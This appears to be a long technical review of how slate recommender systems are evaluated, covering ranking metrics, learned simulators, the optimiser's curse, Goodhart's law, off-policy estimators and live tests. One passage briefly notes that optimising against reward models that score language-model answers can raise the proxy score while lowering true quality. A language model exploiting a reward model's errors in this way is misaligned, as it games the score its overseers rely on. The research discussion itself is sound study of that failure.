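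Ranking metrics can reflect some interactions between items if the labels contain them. Bello and colleagues showed this by simulating users who skip an item that is too similar to one they have already clicked. Their model, Seq2Slate, reached an NDCG of 0.75 over the top ten positions on a Yahoo benchmark, against 0.69 for the best ranker, and 0.59 against 0.53 on a larger Microsoft benchmark. It gained by moving redundant items down the list.

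But the labels stayed fixed when the order changed. If the model had moved the original below its duplicate, the duplicate would still have counted as unclicked, although a user who saw it first might have clicked it. Bello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels come from a different system's rankings, and leave correcting for this to future work.

Ranking metrics also have the advantage of giving credit only for items with a recorded positive response from a real user or a label from a human judge. A bizarre slate of items nobody has clicked therefore gets a low score, whereas a learned simulator might give it a very high one. The same rule can give a good new slate a low score. Anyone with the same data and settings can also reproduce the score, which is harder with a simulator that each research group trains for itself.

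### What slate papers report now

Recent slate papers still rely heavily on ranking metrics, usually with a live test as well. In *HiGR*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a slate generator that Tencent uses for news, videos and web novels. On the public data set KuaiRec, they withhold five items from each user's history and check how well a five-item slate recovers them. They report hit rate (whether the slate contains any relevant item), recall (the share of relevant items it contains) and NDCG. They also measure diversity. In a live test on 5% of traffic, HiGR increased watch time by 1.22% over the existing system.

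List-CVAE, one of the baselines in that paper, comes last on every ranking metric, behind even SASRec and BERT4Rec, which do not generate slates. Its NDCG on Tencent's data is 0.0186, against 0.0831 for the largest version of HiGR. The same kind of model beat greedy rankers on a simulator's score, but it does badly on the metrics its inventors rejected. The data and competitors differ, so this does not show which kind of score was misleading. Neither evaluation measured how real users responded to List-CVAE's slates.

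*Once Generated, Ranked* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) also uses hit rate, recall and NDCG to evaluate OGR, a slate generator for the video platform Kuaishou. On company data, OGR's NDCG is 48% higher than that of Seq2Slate, the best competitor on that measure. In a live test on 3% of traffic, OGR increased effective views by 1.12% over Kuaishou's existing system. Because the two comparisons use different baselines, the gap between the percentages does not show how much NDCG overstates the improvement.

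Both generators also learn from lists ordered in a way that NDCG rewards. Pang and colleagues build their preferred slates by sorting the videos a user engaged with from the strongest response to the weakest, and Hu and colleagues use a similar ordering as one of two training targets. In HiGR, training the model to prefer this order to a random one raises NDCG from 0.0753 to 0.0812. Some of that gain may come from teaching the model an assumption built into NDCG, that the best item belongs first.

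Some reported measures reward a generator for imitating the system that produced the logs. *UGR* (2026), an e-commerce paper, defines hit rate as the agreement between the generated list and the logged list that users saw, so a generator would get a perfect score by reproducing the old system's choices. The paper also reports NDCG, MAP and live results.

Papers still report scores from learned simulators, often under other names. *MetaStrategy* (2026) reports "Evaluator lift", the average relative increase in a learned evaluator's score over a basic generator, so it compares proxy scores. In *Next-Scale Generative Reranking* (2026), from the delivery company Meituan, "hit ratio" measures how consistent the generator is with the evaluator. *DeGRe* (2026) uses a hit rate for reaching the top few per cent of possible orderings, which requires scoring orderings that no user has seen. Hit rates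 may not be comparable across these papers, because some could measure imitation of an old system and others agreement with a learned evaluator.

*SWIM* (Pu, Yang et al., 2026) returns to expected reward. Its evaluator, also built for Kuaishou, multiplies the probability that the user reaches each position by the expected reward there, and sums the results to value the list. DCG also sums a discount times a gain over positions, but its discount depends only on the position and its gain only on the item. In SWIM, a network predicts both from the user's situation and the items shown so far. The evaluator can therefore learn that a second clip of the same goal is worth less than the first, or that it makes the user leave. The drawback is that the value of a new list now depends on a network's predictions about it.

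## How optimised slates exploit a simulator's errors

A simulator can be right about most slates and still lead a generator to the worst one. In the three-item example, a simulator that misses that A and B duplicate each other predicts 1.1 clicks for (A,B) instead of 0.7, but is correct about the other two pairs. A generator that picks the pair with the highest prediction will show everyone (A,B), which gets fewer clicks on average than a pair chosen at random.

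A *reversal* occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. Here, one random pair has an average proxy score of 1.00 and an average true score of 0.87. If a system draws two random pairs and keeps the one with the higher proxy score, the averages become 1.04 and 0.82. With enough draws, they reach 1.1 and 0.7. Inflation without reversal is milder, because the proxy score overstates the true score but both still rise.

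A competent old system makes gaps like this one likely. If its designers knew that duplicates do badly, they kept A and B apart, so the logs contain few of the examples the simulator needs to learn how users respond to the two together.

### Why a low average error gives little protection

Developers usually check a simulator on slates held out from its training data. Suppose (A,B) makes up 1% of the logs and the simulator is exact on everything else. Its average error on held-out slates is then 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 clicks, which looks excellent. But the generator shows only (A,B), so the average error on its output is 0.4 clicks, a hundred times larger.

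The factor of 100 is a *density ratio*, the probability that the generator shows a slate divided by the probability of that slate in the data. Write π(s) for the first probability, μ(s) for the second and e(s) for the size of the simulator's error on slate s. Then

Σ π(s) e(s) = Σ μ(s) × [π(s)/μ(s)] × e(s) ≤ max[π(s)/μ(s)] × Σ μ(s) e(s)

The simulator's average error on the generator's slates is at most its average error on the data times the largest density ratio. If the generator shows a slate that has no chance of appearing in the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

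In the larger of List-CVAE's two tests with simulated users, each training slate fills ten positions uniformly at random from 1,000 items. Each slate has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so a generator that always outputs the same slate has a density ratio of 10³⁰. An average error of 0.001 clicks then bounds the error on that slate at 10²⁷ clicks, even though a prediction for ten items can't be off by more than 10. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 clicks on that slate would require an average error below 10⁻³¹.

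No test set could confirm such a figure. Suppose the simulator badly overrates one in ten million of the 10³⁰ possible slates, or 10²³ slates. A test on a million random slates would still have about a 90% chance of including none of them.

A search for high predictions is more likely to choose a slate if an error raises its prediction, and less likely if an error lowers it. The bound describes the worst case, though, and a network's errors might still happen to be small on the slates that a generator prefers.

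*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how bad the option a model rates highest can be, even with unlimited data. In its example, the decision is a number t between 0 and 1, whose true value rises steadily from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.99, then drops back to 0 at t = 1. The best-fitting straight line through the origin is 0.995t, which explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. But the line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts 0.995 and the true value is 0.

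Sample splitting, a common precaution, does not help in this example. It means training one model to make the choice and another, on separate data, to evaluate it, but with unlimited data both models fit the same line. Similarly, two simulators with the same design, trained on different halves of a company's logs, would share any error caused by the design or by what the old system never showed.

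A more flexible model can fail too, because developers usually use *regularisation*, which limits how far its predictions can follow sparse data. Bastani and colleagues show that this can create the same false gains. In the three-item example, the true effect of putting A beside B is −0.4 clicks. If the pair appears only a few times in the simulator's data and the simulator learns a tenth of that effect, it predicts 1.06 clicks for (A,B), which is still the highest of the three slates. It has to learn more than a quarter of the effect before the search picks the right slate.

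Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a world where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which scores a new policy with a model fitted to past data, produced an estimated employment gain of about 60%. Studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those reported gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, the team behind one of those studies responded with estimates that do not rely on such a model, to establish the gains properly.

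The practice is also common outside recommender systems. Bastani and colleagues found 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimate a model, optimise a decision with it and report an improvement. Of these, 53 measured the improvement with a model, and 35 used the same model that had guided the decision.

### How many clicks the wrong choice costs

Let s′ be the slate with the highest proxy score and s\* the slate with the highest true score. Choosing s′ loses f(s\*) − f(s′) clicks, a quantity known as *regret*. Adding and subtracting the two proxy scores splits it into three parts:

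f(s\*) − f(s′) = [f(s\*) − g(s\*)] + [g(s\*) − g(s′)] + [g(s′) − f(s′)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no slate has a higher proxy score than s′. Dropping it gives

f(s\*) − f(s′) ≤ [f(s\*) − g(s\*)] + [g(s′) − f(s′)]

The loss is at most the amount by which the simulator underestimates the best slate plus the amount by which it overestimates the selected one. In the example, the simulator estimates the best slate, (A,C), correctly and overestimates the selected slate, (A,B), by 0.4 clicks, so the bound is 0.4 clicks. The actual loss is 0.3 clicks, which is the bound minus the 0.1 clicks by which the simulator scores (A,B) above (A,C).

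When a generator picks the slate with the most simulated clicks, its loss relative to the truly best slate is limited by the simulator's errors on those two slates. If the simulator is never off by more than 0.05 clicks on any slate, the generator loses at most 0.1 clicks, but this requires a bound on the error for every slate, not just on the average error.

Inflation does not always lead to a bad choice. If a simulator adds 2 clicks to every slate's score, the chosen slate's score is 2 too high, but the generator still picks the best slate because the error is the same for all of them. A bad choice can also occur without inflation. Suppose the simulator is exact except that it scores the best slate, (A,C), at 0.5 instead of 1.0. The generator then shows (B,C), whose proxy and true scores are both 0.9, and gets 0.1 fewer clicks than the best slate would. A company can measure the inflation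 of s′ by showing it to users, but it can't measure the error on s\* because it doesn't know which slate that is.

### The optimiser's curse

Moving the terms of the same identity around gives a result about inflation:

[g(s′) − f(s′)] − [g(s\*) − f(s\*)] = [f(s\*) − f(s′)] + [g(s′) − g(s\*)] ≥ 0

Both brackets on the right are zero or more, so the simulator inflates the selected slate by at least as much as the best slate. An unbiased simulator's error on any given slate would average zero over many training sets. Its error on s\* therefore averages zero, so the inflation of the selected slate must average zero or more. Ben-Haim (2019) proves this result in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* with essentially the same inequalities.

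Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. For example, a company might estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the company should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest when its error is positive. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same kind of bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

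With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. With ten options it is 1.54 times. It shrinks when the options differ more, because the best one then wins more often on merit. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation.)

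A large catalogue is close to the unfavourable case, because it probably contains vast numbers of slates that are nearly as good as the best. But a simulator will usually make similar errors on two slates that share nine of their ten items, and Smith and Winkler note that positively correlated errors reduce the disappointment. A search over a million candidate slates therefore has far fewer than a million independent chances to find a large error.

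A standard case shows how much a search can gain despite the curse. Suppose the true scores of candidate slates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each proxy score is the true score plus an independent error with the same distribution. Proxy scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest proxy score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Since true scores and errors vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any proxy score. The winner's expected true score is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations above the average slate, and the other 2.3 is inflation.

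| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In this case, the reported score is twice the real one, but the real score keeps rising as the search gets longer. With a perfect simulator, the best of 1,000 candidates would average 3.24, so choosing with the noisy simulator still achieves about 70% of the possible improvement.

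The inflation in the selected candidate's score is also easy to correct. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which here amount to halving every proxy score. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving the prompts given to language models, applies the same idea when it keeps the best of several candidates. It estimates that true gains average 1.02% with a standard deviation of 1.88%. Because the measurement noise has a larger standard deviation, *SAGE* moves each observed gain more than halfway back towards the average. If all candidates are equally noisy, such a correction fixes the reported score without changing which candidate is selected.

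Live experiments with real users have the same problem. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025) point out in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that measured effects are too high when a company uses the same experiments to select and evaluate treatments. A later version of the paper (2026) includes 10,000 simulated experiments in which the Bayesian estimates remain unbiased after selection, provided that the assumed distribution of true effects is correct. A simulator trained without examples of A beside B has a different sort of error, and knowing how true scores usually vary does not show where that error is.

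### What makes the true score fall

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal:

- *Regressional*: selecting for the measure also selects for its noise, as in the table above. No imperfect measure avoids this.
- *Extremal*: selection moves into a region where the old relationship fails. The model may be too simple there, like the simulator that has no A–B interaction, or the world itself may behave differently, for instance if users close the app when every clip is about one match.
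- *Causal*: acting on something that merely accompanies the goal does not produce the goal. If sports clips got many clicks during a tournament, a simulator that doesn't know the date may predict that sports clips will always do well.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other aims takes advantage of the measure, such as a seller who learns which product descriptions the simulator overrates.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the first two to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes regressional error as the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning handles it. A generator can run into the first three just by searching for high predictions, without any intent to deceive.

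Rare large errors are enough to cause a reversal. In this example, the true scores have the same normal distribution as before, but the simulator is exact on 999 slates in 1,000 and adds 10 to the score of the remaining one, whatever its true quality. Its average error is only 0.01, compared with 0.8 in the previous example.

| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true score |
|---|---|---|
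| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

With 100 candidate slates, the simulator has a 90% chance of scoring them all correctly, so the search usually does well. With 3,000, it has a 95% chance of overrating at least one, and the search then picks that slate even if it is mediocre. The reversal therefore occurs with the simulator that has the lower average error of the two.

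The true score recovers in the last rows because all the errors are the same size. With 100,000 candidates, about 100 have the extra 10 points, and the search picks the one with the highest true score among them. If rarer slates had even larger errors, a longer search would find those slates instead, and the true score might not recover.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as the true score plus an error. They keep only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and prove what happens to the average true score of those options as the threshold rises without limit. The result depends on the *tail* of the error's distribution, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the errors are independent of the true scores and have a light enough tail, as normal errors do, the average rises without limit, provided that true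 scores have no upper limit. If the errors are independent but heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than that of the true scores, the average returns to that of a random option.

In the heavy-tailed case, the true score rises at first and then falls back. But if errors are independent, it never drops below the starting average, because a better option always has a better chance of passing the threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that normal errors give only a weak version of Goodhart's law, while power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal's make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the highest scores.

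Clicks on a ten-item slate can't exceed ten, so neither limit applies literally. The result depends on how many of the slates with top predictions would actually get that many clicks. Suppose one slate in 10¹² truly gets more than 9.9 clicks, and the simulator mistakenly predicts more than 9.9 for one slate in 10⁹, an error rate too low for any ordinary test to detect. There are then about 1,000 slates with mistaken predictions for every one that truly gets more than 9.9 clicks, so a generator that picks freely among the top predictions will almost always show a slate whose prediction is wrong.

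Independence is also a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are normal and average zero, but occur only on options of middling quality. Let true scores be standard normal, and let errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect only true scores between −1 and 1. Extreme selection then picks options from that middle range almost exclusively, because a large error is a more common way to get a huge proxy score than real merit. The true score can't rise above 1 in the limit, although much better options exist. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selection favours the top of the middle range, which makes it 1.)

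Logs from a good recommender could produce this pattern. They contain mostly good slates, so a simulator trained on them would learn those well and make its largest errors on mediocre ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality also explains the reversals seen with reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. They suspect this because the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

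The true score drops below that of a random slate, as it does with (A,B), only if the errors favour bad slates. A simulator that leaves out competition between similar items makes such errors, because it overrates a slate most when the items on it compete most, which is also when the slate earns least. A simulator that leaves out a way in which products help each other sell underrates good slates instead, so the generator misses an opportunity but its score is not inflated.

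### How selection enters

Training by gradients or reinforcement learning selects most strongly for high simulator scores. The two-stage methods described earlier change the generator's weights in whatever direction raises the score. Gradients show which small change to a slate's representation would raise the prediction, so a few thousand training steps can produce slates that random drawing almost never would. The procedure does not limit the density ratio unless the developers add a penalty for moving away from the data.

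*Best-of-N sampling* is a milder form of optimisation. The generator proposes N slates and the system shows the one with the highest proxy score, as PSG does. Ben-Haim's formula for the highest of N independent draws implies that the probability density of the highest draw is at most N times that of a single draw. Keeping the best of five slates can therefore multiply the average error on the generator's output by at most five. However, that output may already be far from the logs. If gradient training against the same simulator moved it there, the density ratio from training is multiplied by the ratio from selection.

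Asking List-CVAE for an ideal response also selects among slates, even though the model never maximises a simulator's score directly. When the training slates are random, a perfectly trained List-CVAE has a density ratio of P(ideal response | s) / P(ideal response) for slate s, which can't exceed 1 / P(ideal response). If one random slate in a million gets a click in every position, the ratio is at most a million, far below 10³⁰. The real model also picks the best-matching item for each position, which can concentrate its output further. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal response lies "at or near the edge of the support" of the training responses, and suggest that developers can ask for a less ambitious one.

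This route exploits a simulator's errors only if the simulator influences the training data. In the three-item example, a List-CVAE trained on true responses averages 0.92 clicks. If the mistaken simulator supplies the responses instead, the probability of two clicks on (A,B) rises from 0.06 to 0.30. The generator then shows (A,B) 41% of the time, (A,C) 32% and (B,C) 27%. Its true score falls to 0.85, slightly below that of random slates, while its proxy score is 1.01. Full optimisation does much more damage, lowering the true score to 0.7.

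The simulator also influenced the training data in the tests with synthetic items. In those tests, List-CVAE's slates score close to the maximum of five purchases, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the simulator's limited complexity.

Developers can also select for inflated scores after training, when they choose settings or decide when to stop. Suppose 20 versions of a generator have equal true scores, and their inflation varies normally and independently with a standard deviation of 0.05 clicks. The version with the highest proxy score will be about 0.09 clicks more inflated than the average version. Scoring more slates from each version does not remove this difference, because it comes from the simulator and not from sampling. Early stopping has the same effect when developers save many copies of the generator during training and keep the one with the highest proxy score. In the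 smaller List-CVAE tests, Jiang and colleagues tried many settings for the baselines but fixed List-CVAE's main settings after finding that they made little difference. If they chose the baselines' settings by the simulator's score, this selection inflated the baselines' scores more than List-CVAE's.

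## The case for relying on real users

A simulator's score for a new slate is a prediction about people that remains untested until they respond to the slate. Advocates of simulation largely accept this. Aouali and colleagues would use A/B tests to settle whether simulators pick better candidates than ranking metrics do, and Deffayet and colleagues write that researchers must always complement simulations with real-world experiments. The dispute is mostly about what evidence to use before a live test. A team with 50 candidate generators and time for two live tests has to reject 48 on other evidence. Someone who distrusts simulators would look for that evidence in real behaviour too, by reusing the responses in old logs.

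### Reweighting logged clicks

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS), which Jiang and colleagues rejected along with ranking metrics, reweights the logged responses as follows:

V(π) ≈ (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(sᵢ) / μ(sᵢ)

Here n is the number of logged slates, rᵢ is the number of clicks on slate sᵢ, and the weight π(sᵢ)/μ(sᵢ) is the density ratio from the previous section, where μ is the old system and π is the new one. Jeunen and colleagues' weighted DCG applies the same idea to single positions.

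Suppose an old system shows (A,B) 80% of the time and each of the other two pairs 10% of the time, and a new system would always show (A,C). Each logged showing of (A,C) then gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and all others get 0. In 1,000 showings, (A,C) appears about 100 times and gets about 100 clicks. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 1,000 gives about 1.0 clicks per slate, which is correct. The calculation requires only the old system's probabilities, not a theory of how A and B compete. A company can record those probabilities if the system chooses slates partly at random.

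The IPS estimate is noisy. It needs about 138,000 showings from these logs to bring the standard error down to 0.01 clicks, instead of the earlier 4,800, because nine showings in ten contribute nothing and the tenth counts ten times. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. Swaminathan and colleagues note that this usually reduces the noise but introduces a bias that disappears as the data grow.

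IPS also requires *support*, meaning that the old system had some chance of showing every slate the new one might show. Suppose the old system never put A beside B, and the new one shows (A,B) half the time and (A,C) the other half. The new system's true score is 0.85. Plain IPS converges on 0.50, because it counts no clicks for (A,B), and the variant converges on 1.0, because it leaves out (A,B). More logs of the same kind would not help. But a developer who knows both systems' probabilities can calculate how often the new system shows unsupported slates, whereas the mistaken simulator predicts 1.1 clicks for (A,B) with no sign that anything is missing.

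### Why the weights explode

A log of uniformly random slates gives every possible slate some chance of appearing. But with ten positions and 1,000 items, if the system being evaluated always shows the same slate, any match gets the weight of 10³⁰ calculated earlier. A log of a billion slates will almost certainly contain no match, and the estimate will be zero. A single match with five clicks would make the estimate 5 × 10²¹ clicks per slate. A better formula can't remove this problem in general. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that IPS is minimax optimal, which means no estimator has a substantially smaller worst-case error unless it assumes something about how rewards behave.

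IPS can go badly wrong even without slates. Aouali and colleagues describe an advertiser that shows one item at a time from a catalogue of about a million. In a given situation, the log has a million showings, of which 1% are random exploration. The best item has a click rate of 2% and all the others 1%. Exploration therefore spreads 10,000 showings over a million items, and about 100 of those items get a click, usually on their only showing. Each had a 10⁻⁸ probability of being shown, so IPS estimates its click rate as 10⁸ / 10⁶ = 100, or 10,000%.

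A system trained to maximise this estimate would switch from the best item to one of the lucky hundred and lose half its clicks. Optimisation can therefore exploit noise in an estimate based on real clicks, just as it can exploit a simulator's errors. Developers often cap the weights to keep estimates within possible values, but Aouali and colleagues object that whether one click from one showing beats the existing system then depends on the cap. They conclude that IPS has had little practical impact, despite intense academic study.

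They add that IPS, unlike a simulator, evaluates a slate using only exact matches, not similar slates. Training a smoother or simpler recommender doesn't change that.

### Assuming that positions add up

Swaminathan and colleagues reduce the noise by assuming that a slate's expected reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each position:

f(s) = φ(1, s₁) + φ(2, s₂) + … + φ(k, sₖ)

The term φ(j, a) is the unknown contribution of item a in position j. It can differ in any way between users or search queries, but it can't depend on the other items in the slate. Under this assumption, logged slates that share only one item with a new slate carry information about it. The *pseudoinverse estimator* in effect fits the terms to the logs by least squares and adds up those the new system would use. If the old system chose the item for each position independently, the estimator becomes

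V(π) ≈ (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × [π(sᵢ₁)/μ(sᵢ₁) + … + π(sᵢₖ)/μ(sᵢₖ) − k + 1]

This formula divides by the probability of one item in one position instead of the probability of a whole slate. With uniform logs, ten positions and 1,000 items, the largest weight falls from 10³⁰ to 9,991. About one logged slate in a hundred has at least one item in the same position as the new slate and gets a weight of at least 991. The rest get −9. If slates receive around five clicks, a standard error of about 0.05 clicks still requires a hundred million random slates shown to users. Swaminathan and colleagues also allow logs in which only a small share of the slates is random, but keeping the same error bound then takes proportionally more data, or 100 times as much at a share of 1%.

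As with the weighted DCG, the assumption excludes the interactions that slate generators are meant to use. The three-item example doesn't show this, because contributions of 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C add up to the right total for every pair. Adding a fourth item, D, with a click probability of 0.3 beside any other item, makes the problem visible. The table gives the pseudoinverse estimates with unlimited data from two old systems.

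| Pair | True score | Estimate if the old system showed all pairs equally often | Estimate if it almost never showed A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| (A,C) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| (A,D) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| (B,C) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| (B,D) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| (C,D) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

With evenly mixed logs, the estimator spreads the conflict between A and B over all the pairs and still ranks the best pair first. With logs from a competent system that kept the duplicates apart, it estimates 1.1 clicks for (A,B) and ranks that pair first. The simulator with no A–B interaction makes the same mistake, but here the estimator made it using only clicks from real users.

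The pseudoinverse estimator has done better in experiments than this might suggest. Swaminathan and colleagues, who developed it, compared it with IPS and with the *direct method*, a learned simulator that predicts the reward of a slate and averages its predictions over the new system's slates. They tested 40 combinations of reward, slate size, old system and new system, using search queries with human relevance labels so that they could compute the true reward. Their estimator beat IPS in all 40. The simulators did well with little data, but with more data they often stopped improving or got worse, because they overfitted to the slates the old system preferred. Swaminathan and colleagues describe the pseudoinverse estimator as the only method that worked robustly throughout, though it was not the best in every case.

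Swaminathan and colleagues also used logs from a commercial search engine, with 77 queries, about 22,000 examples and slates of five documents chosen from at most eight. The rewards were the time a user took to find a satisfying result and a broader score of satisfaction, neither of which is additive. The pseudoinverse estimator was consistently more accurate than IPS, and it became more accurate than the simulator once there was a moderate amount of data. But they knew the new system's true value because it could choose only slates in the log, and a slate generator would mostly choose slates that aren't in the log.

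An estimator can guide training well even when its assumption is wrong. Swaminathan and colleagues trained a ranker on the pseudoinverse estimates to maximise a search metric called expected reciprocal rank. In that metric a good document reduces the value of those below it, so the additive assumption is false. The ranker still reached a true score of 0.321 on new queries, compared with 0.311 for a ranker trained directly on human relevance labels. However, the test used uniformly random logs, like those behind the middle column of estimates in the table, and few companies have such logs.

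*Control Variates for Slate Off-Policy Evaluation* (Vlassis, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) reduces the estimator's noise further but still relies on the additive assumption. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest relaxing that assumption by giving each pair of positions its own term. With ten positions and 1,000 items, this would replace 10,000 unknown contributions with the 45 million pairwise interactions counted earlier.

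### Correcting a simulator with real clicks

A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the simulator's average prediction for the new system's slates, then uses the logs to correct it:

V(π) ≈ average of g over the new system's slates + (1/n) × Σ [π(sᵢ)/μ(sᵢ)] × [rᵢ − g(sᵢ)]

When the old system had some chance of showing every slate the new one might show, the estimate is correct on average if either the simulator or the weights are correct. If the old system showed (A,B) 10% of the time, the logs can be used to find that the simulator's prediction of 1.1 is 0.4 too high, and the correction lowers it to 0.7. The weights multiply only the simulator's errors, so a good simulator also makes the estimate less noisy.

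But if the old system never showed (A,B), the correction is zero and the estimate remains 1.1. For ten-item slates the weights are as extreme as before, so in practice most new slates keep their simulated score. Swaminathan and colleagues propose a doubly robust version of the pseudoinverse estimator as future work. It would require only that the simulator's errors be additive, so the simulator could account for any interactions it had learned correctly.

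### Live tests

A live test avoids all these assumptions because it shows the new system's slates to real users. The number of showings it needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect. Suppose the old system averages 1.00 clicks per slate and the new one 1.01, and the clicks vary as they do for (A,C). Detecting the difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 75,000 showings of each system. Detecting a gain of 0.1% takes about 7.5 million. Practical numbers are higher because real users vary more than this and repeated visits by one person are not independent. Recent slate generators such as HiGR and OGR typically achieve gains of around 1% in live tests.

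A large site can run some tests of that size, but not one for every setting of every model. Deffayet and colleagues point out that most researchers have no live system. The risk of worsening the service is greatest when a system learns from its own experiments, because it has to show people things they dislike to learn what those are.

The result also applies only to one site's users over a few weeks, and another group can't repeat it. It shows which system got more clicks but rarely why, because nobody can observe whether a user overlooked an item or disliked it. A simulator with a hand-written user model records which of these happened.

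### How biased logs reach the trained recommender

A simulator built from logs learns from real behaviour, but what it learns depends on how the logs were produced. *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020) traced a bias of this kind from the logs through a simulator and into the recommenders trained on that simulator.

People tend to rate things they like. Huang and colleagues used two data sets that include ratings of both items users chose and items picked at random. In Yahoo!R3, 15,400 users gave about 300,000 ratings to items they chose from 1,000, and 5,400 of these users also rated ten random items each. Five-star ratings make up 24.6% of the ratings for chosen items and 2.6% of those for random items. In Coat, 290 users each rated 24 items they chose and 16 random ones, out of 300.

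Huang and colleagues first built two simulators from the self-chosen ratings. Both predict every user's rating of every item, and a simulated user clicks an item if the predicted rating is above 3. One simulator treats the logged ratings as a fair sample. The other, called SOFA, weights each rating by the inverse of its estimated chance of being in the log. This applies IPS to one user and one item at a time, which keeps the weights manageable. They then trained the same reinforcement-learning recommender in each simulator, where it showed one item per turn for ten turns. Finally, they tested both recommenders in a third simulator, built from the random ratings.

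On Yahoo!R3, the uncorrected simulator correctly predicted whether a user would click a random item 76% of the time, and the corrected one 89%. On Coat, both scored about 83%. The recommender trained in the uncorrected simulator consistently collected more clicks during training than the one trained in the corrected simulator, but mostly fewer in the final test. Choosing by training score would therefore have meant picking the worse recommender. The exception was a version of the Yahoo!R3 test that allowed only randomly chosen items the user had rated, where the two performed about the same.

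Huang and colleagues also generated artificial data to vary the strength of the bias. At full strength, users would rate 8.8% of all items above 3, but the chosen probabilities imply that about half of the logged ratings are above 3. The correction helped when the bias was strong, but when it was weak, the corrected simulator produced worse recommenders over ten turns, probably because the noise the weights added did more harm than the bias they removed.

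This is good evidence that a flaw in the logs can carry through to the finished recommender. It is weaker evidence of how much damage the flaw would do with real people, because the final evaluation also used a simulator. In the less restricted version of the test, even the ratings were mostly predictions. The experiment also showed one item at a time, so it involved no interactions between items in a slate. The purchase data in the List-CVAE tests have a similar flaw, though, because those slates contain only products that shoppers had already clicked.

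### What known users can reveal

Aouali and colleagues consider the objection that a good simulator needs to understand users at least as well as the recommender does. They reply that testing learning methods does not require this. The simulated users' preferences only have to be hard enough to discover, and the researcher who specified them can check whether a method has found them, which nobody can do with real logs.

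In one experiment with their simulator SARDINE, Deffayet and colleagues created logs from a system that sorts ten items in the worst possible order, from least to most relevant. Simulated users look at the top of the list more often, so bad items got many views and good ones few. Two models then learned from these logs and re-sorted the items.

| System | Clicks per session, users with fixed tastes | Clicks per session, users who get bored |
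|---|---|---|
| Worst possible order (the source of the logs) | 8.82 | 8.47 |
| Sorted by raw click rate | 9.28 | 8.97 |
| Sorted by a position-based click model | 21.17 | 13.14 |
| Sorted by true relevance | 21.45 | 13.69 |

Ranking items by raw click rates barely improved on the worst order. The position-based model, which separates an item's appeal from the chance that users look at its position, closed 98% of the gap to the true order when tastes were fixed, and 89% when users could get bored. But its estimates of how often users look at each position were quite inaccurate, and boredom made them worse. Only someone who knew the true viewing probabilities could have noticed the errors, because the ranking was nearly right. The estimates matter if a company later uses them as weights, as the corrected DCG does.

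The position-based model had an advantage here because SARDINE's users also follow a position-based formula. Deffayet and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with mismatched formulas. The result shows that the method can undo position bias when it has the right kind of model, but not how well it works when people behave differently.

Another experiment by Deffayet and colleagues bears on List-CVAE, whose item embeddings came from the same network that scored it. They compared several slate recommenders that had the exact item descriptions used inside the simulator, then repeated the test with descriptions learned from logged clicks. The winner of the first test, a simple method called SAC + Top-K, fell to the level of a baseline it had clearly beaten, and another method, HAC, fell below one it had outperformed. A recommender based on a variational auto-encoder, the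 family List-CVAE belongs to, lost the least performance. Access to the simulator's internal descriptions can therefore change which method looks best. A live test would not have isolated that cause, because no real site has perfect item descriptions to give the recommenders.

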